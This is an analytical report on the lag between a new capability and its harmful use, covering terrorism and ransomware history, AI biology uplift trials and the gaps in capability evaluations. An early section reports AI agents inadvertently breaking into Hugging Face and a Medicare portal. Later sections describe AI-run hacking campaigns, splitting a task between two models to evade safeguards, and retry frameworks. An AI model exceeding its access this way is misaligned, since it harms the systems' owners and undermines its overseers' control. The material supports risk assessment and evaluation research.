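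### Harm that nobody planned

AI agents have also caused harm that no person had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. It also disclosed that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare portal.

These incidents show that an agent can do something harmful without a person first having the idea or the motive. They are not evidence that agents can invent new kinds of harm, because breaking into computers is a familiar one. People may also learn from such accidents. Lenat's almost unhittable ship began as a lifeboat that happened to survive a simulated battle. Similarly, a criminal who reads about an agent's unexpected break-in could repeat it deliberately.

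## What delayed each use

Only three of the eleven uses in the table below seem to have been delayed mainly because nobody had thought of them. For most of the others, people had the idea years before anyone could make it work. The lag is the time from the capability to the first effective use, and many of the dates are approximate.

| Use | Capability | Described | First attempt | First effective use | Imitation | Lag | Last condition to arrive |
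|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motor on every factory machine | 1885 | By 1895 | By 1900 | By 1901 | 1920s | 15 years, or 35 to common use | Suitable tools and buildings |
| Deck park on USS Langley | 1922 | 1925–26 | 1925–26 | 1926 | Late 1920s | 3–4 years | Idea |
| Armoured divisions | 1916–31 | 1918 | 1927 (trials) | 1940 | 1940s | 9–24 years | Organisation and a war |
| Aum's biological weapons | Before 1990, for states | Before 1990 | 1990 | Never | None | No success | Skill, which never arrived |
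| Aum's nerve gas | 1940s, for states | By 1993 | 1993 | 1994 | None comparable | About 50 years | Motive, then skill |
| Airliners as weapons | 1950s | By 1973 | 1974 | 2001 | None comparable | Over 40 years | Pilots willing to die |
| Ransomware with sound encryption | By 1996 | 1996 | 2005 or earlier | 2013 | 2014 | 17 years | Payment and infected computers |
| Threats to leak stolen files | Long before 2019 | Partly in 1996 | 2019 | 2019–20 | 2020 | Probably many years | Idea |
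| Islamic State drone bombs | 2013 | By 2003 | By 2016 | 2016–17 | April 2017 | 3–4 years | Practice and supplies |
| GTG-1002's AI-run spying | 2025 | By 2025 | By September 2025 | September 2025 | 2026 | Probably months | Probably the idea |
| AI-run break-ins by criminals | Early to mid-2026 | By July 2025 | Early 2026 | August 2026 | Autumn 2026 | 1–7 months | Probably cheap, capable models |

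The length of some lags depends on which events are taken as the start and end. A tank of 1916 could cross a trench but could not have driven to the English Channel in ten days. The lag for armoured divisions is 24 years if counted from the Somme, or nine if counted from the first brigade that manoeuvred by radio. The lag for ransomware falls from 17 years to nine if Gpcode, which encrypted files for ransom in 2005, earned enough to count as a success.

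Sources disagree about whether ARTEX came out in July or August 2026. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which favours July, cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX consoles that were visible online at some point between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the software on 8 October. Some of the consoles belong to researchers, but the count suggests that most of the copying happened in October and November.

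### Where the idea was missing

The deck park on USS Langley fits the missing-idea explanation best. The ship and its aircraft were already there, and results improved within months of the change in routine. Leak extortion and GTG-1002's campaign are probably similar, because the attackers in both cases used tools already available.

Ransomware does not fit the pattern of a use delayed until someone thought of it, because the encryption design was public long before criminals could profit from it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme fits even less well, because the group had the idea from the start but never acquired the skill.

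Whether a missing idea delayed September 11 depends on how complete an idea has to be. The idea was available for decades if Byck's 1974 plan counts. But if an operational concept must include someone who will fly the plane, it probably dates from the mid-1990s and was missing for most of the lag.

ARTEX is also ambiguous, because a criminal who installs a free framework gets the operational concept and much of the skill at the same time. Cheap models seem to have become good enough after the first frameworks appeared, but the date when the models did is only an estimate.

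### What the histories leave out

The table probably understates how often a harmful use was delayed because nobody had thought of it. People can write about a threat before attackers have the skill or complement they need, as they have with biological terrorism, but not before someone has had the idea. A capability also has no date of first harmful use until someone uses it that way, so the longest delays of this kind may still be going on.

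Hindsight can also make an idea look more common than it was, because investigators find earlier versions of an attack once they know what to look for. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) reports that the terrorism researcher Adam Dolnik counted 22 occasions between 1973 and 2001 on which someone considered flying an aircraft into a building. It is hard to say whether 22 is a large number, because nobody has searched as thoroughly for early versions of attacks that never took place.

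Rasmussen and Hafez invited 15 experts to a workshop on seven terrorist attacks, chosen because each was innovative. The experts found that leaders had played a central part in nearly all of them, by demanding or paying for something new. The workshop had a similar difficulty, however, because it included no failed or foiled plots for comparison, and Rasmussen and Hafez acknowledge that groups that never innovated may have had the same characteristics. The experts also thought that police or intelligence work could have given warning of five of the attacks, but that the meaning of the signs became clear only afterwards.

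On the other hand, historians may give ideas too much credit, because ideas are often easier to tell as stories than gradual improvements in payment systems or training. The angled flight deck, for example, has an inventor, a sketch and an exact date.

Better evidence comes from people who noticed a capability before it was widely exploited. Dolnik (2006), in *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, was surprised that terrorists so rarely drove vehicles into crowds. Such attacks took little preparation, and there had been cases since at least 1971. The lorry attack in Nice came ten years later, and over the next thirteen months attackers drove into crowds in Berlin, London and Barcelona. The vehicles, the skill and the basic idea had existed for decades, so the change probably came from a new motive, or from seeing how many people such an attack could kill.

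### Slow to invent, quick to copy

Dolnik considers terrorists conservative. He reviewed about fifty years of their operations and found very few that were creative in any way. Most advances came from refining familiar tactics and making better use of existing civilian technology. Terrorists also increasingly combined tactics or carried out several attacks at once. Even a known method could take decades to become common. The first confirmed letter bomb dates from 1895, but the great wave came in 1972, when three groups sent hundreds. He found that groups under pressure usually adjust methods they already know. The exceptions tend to be fascinated by a particular weapon, as Aum was. In *Terrorist Innovation*, Dolnik (2016) still held that the technologies terrorists use are "never completely new".

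Martha Crenshaw, a political scientist who took part in the 2010 workshop, disagrees that innovation is rare. She thinks researchers overlook gradual adaptation and new methods that nobody else copies. The disagreement is partly about what "innovation" means, since Dolnik also finds that terrorists steadily improve old methods.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, another political scientist, puts more weight on access. In her book *Power to the People* she distinguishes "closed" technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments control, from "open" ones that the public can buy and adapt. She argues that violent groups adopt a new technology quickly when it is cheap, simple and easy to get. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book, discusses her main example, dynamite. Mines and railways created a huge market for it, and manufacturers soon sold as many as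 125 varieties. Armies found it too unstable for long-range artillery, but anarchists and nationalists worked out how to use it in small bombs. By contrast, the Soviet army adopted the AK-47 rifle in 1948, but the rifle began to spread only after the government stopped keeping it from other countries in 1956.

Cronin also found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported dynamite bombings happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. This suggests that access mattered, although factories may also have stood near the industrial cities where many radicals lived. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, wonders why the book covers dynamite and the AK-47 but not other small arms. She calls this a quibble, but two of the most successful weapons in history are a poor guide to how quickly groups take up an ordinary one. In *Terrorist Innovation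 in the Digital Age*, Cronin accepts that most attacks still rely on familiar tools.

Dolnik and Cronin can both be right if violent groups are slow to invent but quick to copy. Dass, whose study of terrorist drones is summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026), finds that groups often imitate tactics that have worked for others. Criminals can copy even faster. In August 1980 a hijacker trying to reach Cuba found a new way to threaten an airline crew, and Dolnik reports at least a dozen attempts to copy it within two weeks. Iraqi forces copied the Islamic State's drone bombs in about three months, and other gangs copied CryptoLocker in less than a year. The September 11 attacks and Aum's use of sarin had no comparable imitators, probably because passengers had learned to fight back and few groups had chemists like Aum's. When a method is cheap and needs little skill, defenders may have only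 weeks or months after its first success before others copy it.

### How a longer lag can help or harm

A simple model shows how the lag affects the damage. Suppose a new technology could do one unit of harm a year if attackers made full use of it, and that this potential doubles every two years. Actual harm stays at zero until attackers meet the last condition, and then jumps to the full potential. Once defenders start work, they halve the harm every year. If L is the lag, t is the number of years since the capability appeared and d is the number of years defenders have been at work, then:

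Harm per year = 0 while t is less than L

Harm per year = 2^(t/2) × (1/2)^d from then on

| | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders start at the first attack** | | |
| Harm per year at first use | 2 | 16 |
| Total harm from then on | 5.8 | 46 |
| **Defenders start when the capability appears** | | |
| Harm per year at first use | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Total harm from then on | 1.4 | 0.2 |

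An eight-year lag gives four times as much warning as a two-year lag, but if nobody uses the time, the jump and the total harm are both eight times as large. If defenders start at once, the total harm is instead an eighth as large as with the shorter lag. For the longer lag to help, they must also reduce harm faster than the technology increases it. If they could halve the harm only every four years, even an immediate start would leave a jump of 4 after eight years, compared with 1.4 after two.

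Even if nobody ever improved the defences, a longer lag would reduce the total harm done by any given date, because the attacks would start later. A lag is therefore not harmful in itself, and the argument that danger builds up unnoticed depends on a further claim, such as that small early attacks would have made people prepare, or that a sudden shock does more damage than the same harm spread over years.

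The history of hijacking supports the claim about early attacks. Frequent hijackings led the United States to require metal detectors at airports and to agree with Cuba on the return of some hijackers. Attempts in the US fell from 31 to three in the first year, according to Dolnik. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, officials worried more about bombs and less about hijackers. Dolnik thinks this helped open gaps in security. Until September 2001, for example, passengers could carry short knives on American domestic flights.

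Early internet attacks had a similar effect. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that fifteen-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded with better updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. They also warn governments against relying mainly on keeping dangerous AI systems out of circulation. In the model's terms, that policy would make access the last missing condition. A breakthrough that made these systems cheaper to train could then suddenly provide access, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

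The model exaggerates the jump in some cases. CryptoLocker probably earned several million dollars, and annual ransom payments did not approach a billion dollars until 2020. Drones fit the model better, since the Islamic State went from its first drone killings to at least 60 attacks a month in about half a year. With AI, potential harm may grow much faster than the model assumes. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If potential harm doubled that quickly, a two-year lag would produce a jump of about 34 times. Potential harm probably grows more slowly, because a longer task does not always do more damage.

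### What defenders can do in the interval

If attackers lack a skill or a complement, defenders already know what kind of attack to expect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the example of phishing emails aimed at a company's staff. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find, let fewer people open sensitive files, and plant false documents so that stolen information is less useful. Defenders can also watch for the missing skill or complement to become available, as someone worried about ransomware in 2010 might have watched for new ways to pay anonymously.

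If nobody has thought of an attack yet, nobody can design a defence specifically against it, but some measures help against many kinds of attack. Backups let a company recover its files whatever destroyed them. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, but she warns that there may not be enough time.

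Broad preparation is also hard to organise. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a government can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. In 2026 even a specific warning left little time to prepare, because AI-assisted attacks rose sharply only a few months after the Five Eyes alliance warned of them.

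## Uplift trials in biology

Uplift trials in biology test whether AI can supply the kind of skill Aum Shinrikyo never acquired. In the largest laboratory trial so far, volunteers with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than volunteers with only the internet. In another study, similar models made novices about four times as accurate at written and computing tasks.

### The Active Site trial

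*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in, and then worked alone for up to 156 hours over eight weeks.

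Staff told the participants what result to produce but not how. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Active Site called three of them "core" tasks because anyone building a virus this way would have to succeed at all three. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

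| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extra: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row shows the trial's main measure, which was completing all three core tasks. Only four participants with AI and five without it did so. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

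Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices can do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% could do it with AI, but the interval allows anything from 15% to 52%. The trial is compatible with AI making novices somewhat worse, making no difference, or more than doubling their success. It makes a much larger effect unlikely, at least for these models and tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after they knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had committed to in advance.

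Several other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about one time in forty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard of one time in two hundred for new claims of this kind.

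AI helped least with assembling DNA. The models often gave the wrong sequences and materials, and novices were unlikely to notice. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging whether cells look healthy, are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

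### What forecasters had expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecast for the rate of completing all three core tasks was 12% with the internet and more than double that, 27%, with AI.

The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the virologists may have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner. Even the superforecasters expected AI to help much more than it appeared to.

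Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant killing at least 100,000 people or doing $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although 30 forecasters did not change theirs and nine raised it. The median would have risen to 0.7% if a hypothetical repeat of the trial had found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

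So these forecasters think a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory skill would roughly double the risk. This is plausible if an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a place to work, none of which the trial measured. The forecasters did not expect such an increase soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it repeated it in 2030. The low result they had just seen may have influenced them too much. Parry and colleagues also note that AI models' scores on standard tests have recently risen faster than most forecasters expected.

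### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, all done on computers. Some problems were multiple-choice questions, while others required programming and took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

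The lower end of this interval is just above the upper end of Active Site's. The two studies measured different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but chance is a poor explanation for such a large difference. Better models do not explain it either, because both studies used much the same ones, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The difference is probably due mainly to the kind of task. A novice can finish a written question by copying a correct answer from a model, but in the laboratory still has to do the work by hand and figure out what went wrong.

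The fourfold figure also has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the researchers could compare them, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison probably makes the novices look better than they were.

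A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found hints that AI helps with practical laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then found the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other.

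A difference of one person out of five is no evidence of an effect. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced any difference between the groups. The pilot was more useful for showing how AI can mislead beginners. In an early version, a model that could see and talk repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that almost nobody in the internet-only group should be able to finish the task, because otherwise AI has little room to improve the result. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, because so few people finished in either group that the researchers could learn little from the main measure. It is hard to choose a suitable task without first testing it on many people, which takes time and money.

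### Trials by AI developers

Novices may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will make experts more dangerous before it does the same for novices, and that experts matter more for the worst risks.

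Developers have tested people at several levels of skill, mostly by asking them to write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial for only Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. That is a large gain, but the groups were very small.

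In April 2026 Anthropic published two more such trials, for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with PhD-level training wrote instructions for a difficult task in virology. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki summary of the results, those with the model averaged 4.3 critical errors, while those with only the internet averaged 11.6. People using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made about 6.5. But nobody produced a complete set of instructions, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the same document. The other trial asked for plans for a biological catastrophe, and graders found none that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

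These results resemble Active Site's in that AI helped people get further but didn't get many of them to the end. A single critical error can ruin an experiment, so reducing the number of critical errors from twelve to four may make no practical difference, but eliminating the last four could make a large one.

Anthropic's conclusions have become more worrying as its models have improved. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These conclusions do not contradict the Active Site trial, which used models more than a year older. Anthropic also has reason to be cautious,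 since wrongly ruling out a danger could be much worse than adding safeguards too early.

### What the designers choose in advance

All these studies gave participants a goal. The clearest example is Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 140 of them worked on biological weapons. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without AI and returned on another day to improve it with the model.

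The researchers divided a biological attack into steps and did the first ones themselves, choosing a type of weapon, an agent and a target. They gave each participant a budget of $7,500 and a page describing an imaginary attacker's life and motives. The participants then planned the remaining steps, such as obtaining supplies and avoiding the police.

Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. To count as "material uplift", AI had to improve a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people starting from nothing and for people revising a plan. The biological plans did not meet this standard. Only the radiological ones did, and Amazon then changed its model's training and filters until the model passed a repeat of the test.

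The table compares what the designers and the participants decided in each study.

| Study | What the designers decided | What the participants decided |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based novice study | The questions and the correct answers | How to find and check an answer |
| Los Alamos pilot | The experiment, materials and equipment | How to carry out each stage |
| Active Site trial | The goals, equipment and available materials | The method, and which materials to use |
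| Anthropic's 2025 trial | The aim of acquiring a biological weapon | How to acquire it |
| Amazon's study | The weapon, target, budget and motive | How to carry out the attack, on paper |

These studies measure how much AI helps people carry out a given use, but provide little evidence about whether it helps them find a new one. Even an excellent suggestion from a model for a different attack would not have affected the results. In Amazon's study, for example, a participant who learned from the model that another target would be easier to attack would have had no use for the information.

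The Active Site trial comes closest to testing whether people can come up with ideas, because it let participants choose their method. But its tasks had standard solutions, unlike the problem that USS Langley's crews solved with the deck park, so it tested participants' ability to find and carry out a known method more than their ability to invent one.

Anthropic's judgement about new weapons is partly an exception. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that it depends mostly on testers finding the model's strategic judgement and ideas too weak. But the testers started from the aim of making a chemical or biological weapon, so their tests would not cover someone who thought of a harmful use of biology that did not involve a weapon in the usual sense.

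A trial that finds little uplift can be correct and still be a poor guide to the danger. For example, AI might barely improve a novice's chance of building a virus but suggest another way to cause harm that needs much less laboratory skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about a specific combination of people, tasks, settings and AI systems. By that standard, the Active Site trial is evidence about novices doing five laboratory tasks with the models of mid-2025.

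This gap may be less serious for biology than for computer crime. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 89 plots in which someone apparently intended to release a biological agent. Only 23 led to the use of one, and none caused as many as 100 casualties. Most people who had the idea failed at a later stage, as Aum did, so it makes sense to test whether AI would have helped them. But a list of plots cannot include attacks nobody has thought of, and Esvelt's experiment involved a biological threat that even experts had overlooked.

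### The case for fixed tasks

Designers have good reasons to choose the task themselves, one of which is that it makes the groups easier to compare. If participants could choose any attack, one might write a good plan for something easy and another a poor plan for something hard. Random assignment would even out some of these differences, but only with many participants. AI could also change which attacks people chose, and graders would then have to decide whether a weak plan for a worse attack was more dangerous than a strong plan for a milder one.

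Graders disagree even when everyone plans the same attack. Amazon's technical experts gave the biological plans written with AI an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, while its experts on terrorism and crime gave them 25%. These figures are guesses, since nobody carried out the plans. The scores would probably be even less reliable if each plan described a different attack.

Designers can also argue that attackers are most likely to use known routes. Amazon based its imaginary attackers on real types of people, and Dolnik's research suggests that terrorists mostly refine familiar methods. Anyone asking whether AI will cause more attacks in the next year should probably begin with methods that attackers have already tried. This argument is weaker for rare attacks that could kill very many people, because a new method would need to succeed only once.

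The ethical problems are harder to solve. Active Site could replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one because it knew which skills it wanted to measure, but nobody can prepare a harmless substitute for an idea that does not exist yet. If an open-ended trial worked, some volunteers would go home with a new, workable plan for causing harm. The researchers would also have a record of the plan that they could not safely publish, so other scientists could not check how good it was. Active Site used only low-risk materials in its trial and still asked outside experts to assess the ethical risks before it published the results.

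One of the people who ran the Active Site trial discusses the practical difficulties in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial covered a single threat model, novices doing laboratory work with AI. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. The writer thinks a shortage of capable staff limits such trials more than a lack of money does. The writer also recommends starting pilot studies with experts soon, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the research is new.

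These arguments justify testing known uses first, but they do not make the results informative about unknown uses. A developer that publishes a low score could reasonably say that its model gives novices little help with the task tested, but not that it gives them little help in causing biological harm.

### Learning to use the tool

A trial can also underestimate AI because the participants are still learning to use it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of the participants' experiments. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with the same kind of model. The novices must sometimes have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them.

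More practice with AI might help, but the evidence is mixed. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't show that practice is useless, because people may have used AI more when they were struggling. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, probably because they had learned how often the models were wrong. The internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

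Amazon's participants had even less time to learn, since they spent six hours on a plan and at most another four revising it. A real attacker could spend months finding out which questions a model answers well. Attackers can also benefit from other people's work. METR's author points out that outsiders may take months to build tools and techniques that make a model more useful. With ARTEX, an example from computer security, the user no longer needs to know how to direct the model at each stage.

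A trial that starts soon after a model's release therefore measures what people can do with it before they have learned much about using it. Early studies of electric motors would have had the same problem, because most factories were still using them to turn the old shafts. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as AI changes, and METR's author suggests running trials about twice a year. If novices do better in a later trial, it will be hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better models and how much from people knowing how to use them. Giving some participants in the later trial the 2025 models would help separate the two, if the companies still offered them.

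## What capability evaluations measure and miss

Uplift trials take months, so AI developers mostly rely on faster tests of the model itself when deciding whether to release it. These tests are good at measuring whether a model can carry out the attacks the testers have in mind. They also provide some evidence about attacks nobody has thought of, because a new kind of attack may require the same skills as an old one.

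### From threat model to release

Google's tests of the hacking ability of Gemini 3 Pro, a model it released in November 2025, are a well-documented example. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They started with Google threat analysts' records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and with databases of major incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack, such as phishing, malicious software, and attacks through flaws unknown to the program's maker. They preferred types that were common, serious and likely to become easier with AI.

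They then divided attacks into seven stages, from studying the target to stealing or destroying its data. They looked for the stages that require the most time, money or skill, because AI helps an attacker more when it makes those stages easier or less expensive. To test models on these stages, they used 50 puzzles that the company Pattern Labs had kept private so that the answers would not be in any model's training data. In each puzzle, the model attacks a practice system to try to find a hidden piece of text.

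Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results and the decision that followed:

| Step | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Asked experts what each stage of more than ten major past attacks had cost, and how much of it AI could take over |
| Task suite | Used the 12 hardest puzzles, each testing a single skill, and 13 new simulated attacks with several stages |
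| Score | 11 of the 12 puzzles solved, and none of the 13 attacks completed |
| Threshold | Found that the model had passed the "alert threshold" but not the "critical capability level" |
| Decision | Released the model and kept its safeguards against misuse |

The alert threshold is an early warning for the critical level, which a model reaches when it helps enough with major cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm. No test score determines whether a model has reached that level, so Google's experts had to interpret the results. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard puzzles, a large improvement on the six solved by the Gemini 2.5 models. But the experts gave more weight to the simulated attacks, which the model had to complete from start to finish and never did.

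The decision was reasonable, but it depended on preliminary results from new tests, which Google had developed because it expected the old puzzles to become too easy. A developer that adds a harder test whenever its models pass the old one can always point to a test they fail. Adding harder tests may be good practice, since they are often more realistic, but outsiders can judge the practice properly only if the developer says in advance what result would count as critical.

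### When testers don't have to guess the use

The best argument for this kind of testing is that nobody has to predict the attack. Shah and colleagues call this argument an inability safety case. If every way of causing a certain harm requires a skill that the model lacks, a clever plan will not give the model that skill. Someone with a new idea for a computer attack would probably still have to study the target, write or run software, and avoid detection. Google's puzzles test these skills separately, so a low score is evidence about both familiar attacks and ones that nobody has described.

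The history of Aum Shinrikyo supports this reasoning. A new idea for spreading disease would not have helped the sect much, because it could not produce a working biological weapon. If an AI model had been equally bad at the laboratory work, a tester would not have needed to know which attack the sect was planning to conclude that the model would be little help.

The argument holds only if the missing skill is necessary for every route to the harm and the attacker can't get it elsewhere. Attackers often can, because they have their own skills and tools. In GTG-1002's espionage campaign, people chose the targets and checked the results while Claude did the routine work. Gemini 3 Pro's failure to complete an attack alone is weak evidence about what it could do for a team like that. Its high score on the separate puzzles is more relevant.

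The inability argument also no longer holds once a model passes the tests. In computer security, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models in 2023 could do tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years'. Once a model passes, its developer must argue instead that safeguards such as refusing harmful requests, monitoring users or restricting access are good enough. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that in September 2026 Google gave a newer model to computer-security defenders before other users.

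### Uses that the tests leave out

Testers can assess a misuse only after someone has identified it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, accept this limit and suggest several ways to find misuses, including asking experts, studying past incidents and reviewing published lists of risks. Most of these methods start from what someone already knows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the technique and the likely damage. Specific scenarios give testers something to measure, but they direct attention towards familiar attacks.

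Different developers are likely to miss the same harmful uses. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that nearly all set thresholds for computer attacks and weapons of mass destruction. All twelve could miss a harmful use outside these areas.

A new use can also go unnoticed within a familiar area. Suppose someone had applied Google's method to ransomware in 2018. Past attacks would all have involved locking files, and the difficult stages would have included getting into the network and spreading through it. Copying files and publishing them would have looked too easy to be worth testing. Yet by the end of 2020, threatening to publish stolen files had become a standard part of ransomware attacks. Looking for difficult stages is a good way to find out how AI could make known attacks easier, but a poor way to find new uses for something that is already easy.

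Attackers can also combine tools that look safe on their own. In 2024 the computer scientists Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested this with pairs of AI models. A weak model without safeguards divided a harmful task into parts, sent the difficult but innocent-looking ones to a stronger model, and used the answers to complete the task. The pair succeeded much more often than either model alone. A developer that tests only its own model would miss this risk, and it cannot easily test every combination because it does not know which other models people will have.

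### The same model with more tries

A better way of working can greatly improve an attacker's chances even if the model stays the same. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.8%

Now suppose someone builds an agentic framework that lets the model try each step up to three times. The model fails a step only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. It therefore gets through each step 93.6% of the time and all five steps 71.8% of the time, which makes the attack about nine times as likely to succeed as before.

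This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that the model notices every failure, and that a failure costs nothing. The gain is much smaller if these assumptions are wrong:

| After a failed try | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| The attack ends | 7.8% |
| The model tries again, up to three tries in all | 71.8% |
| The same, but half of all failures end the attack | 22.8% |
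| The model tries again but always repeats the same mistake | 7.8% |

A failure could end an attack if the model doesn't notice it and carries on with a bad result, or if the failure alerts the defenders. In real attacks, probably only some failures do this. GTG-1002's operators had to check for passwords that Claude had wrongly reported as working, and Rodriguez and colleagues saw an earlier Gemini model get stuck making small changes to a plan that had already failed. But many failures in hacking are obvious and harmless, such as an error message on the attacker's own computer.

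A tester who ran the whole attack ten times without allowing retries would have a 45% chance of seeing no successes, and might wrongly conclude that this model was incapable. Measuring each step separately would reveal the danger. Google partly avoids the problem because its test software prompts models to reconsider their plans as they work.

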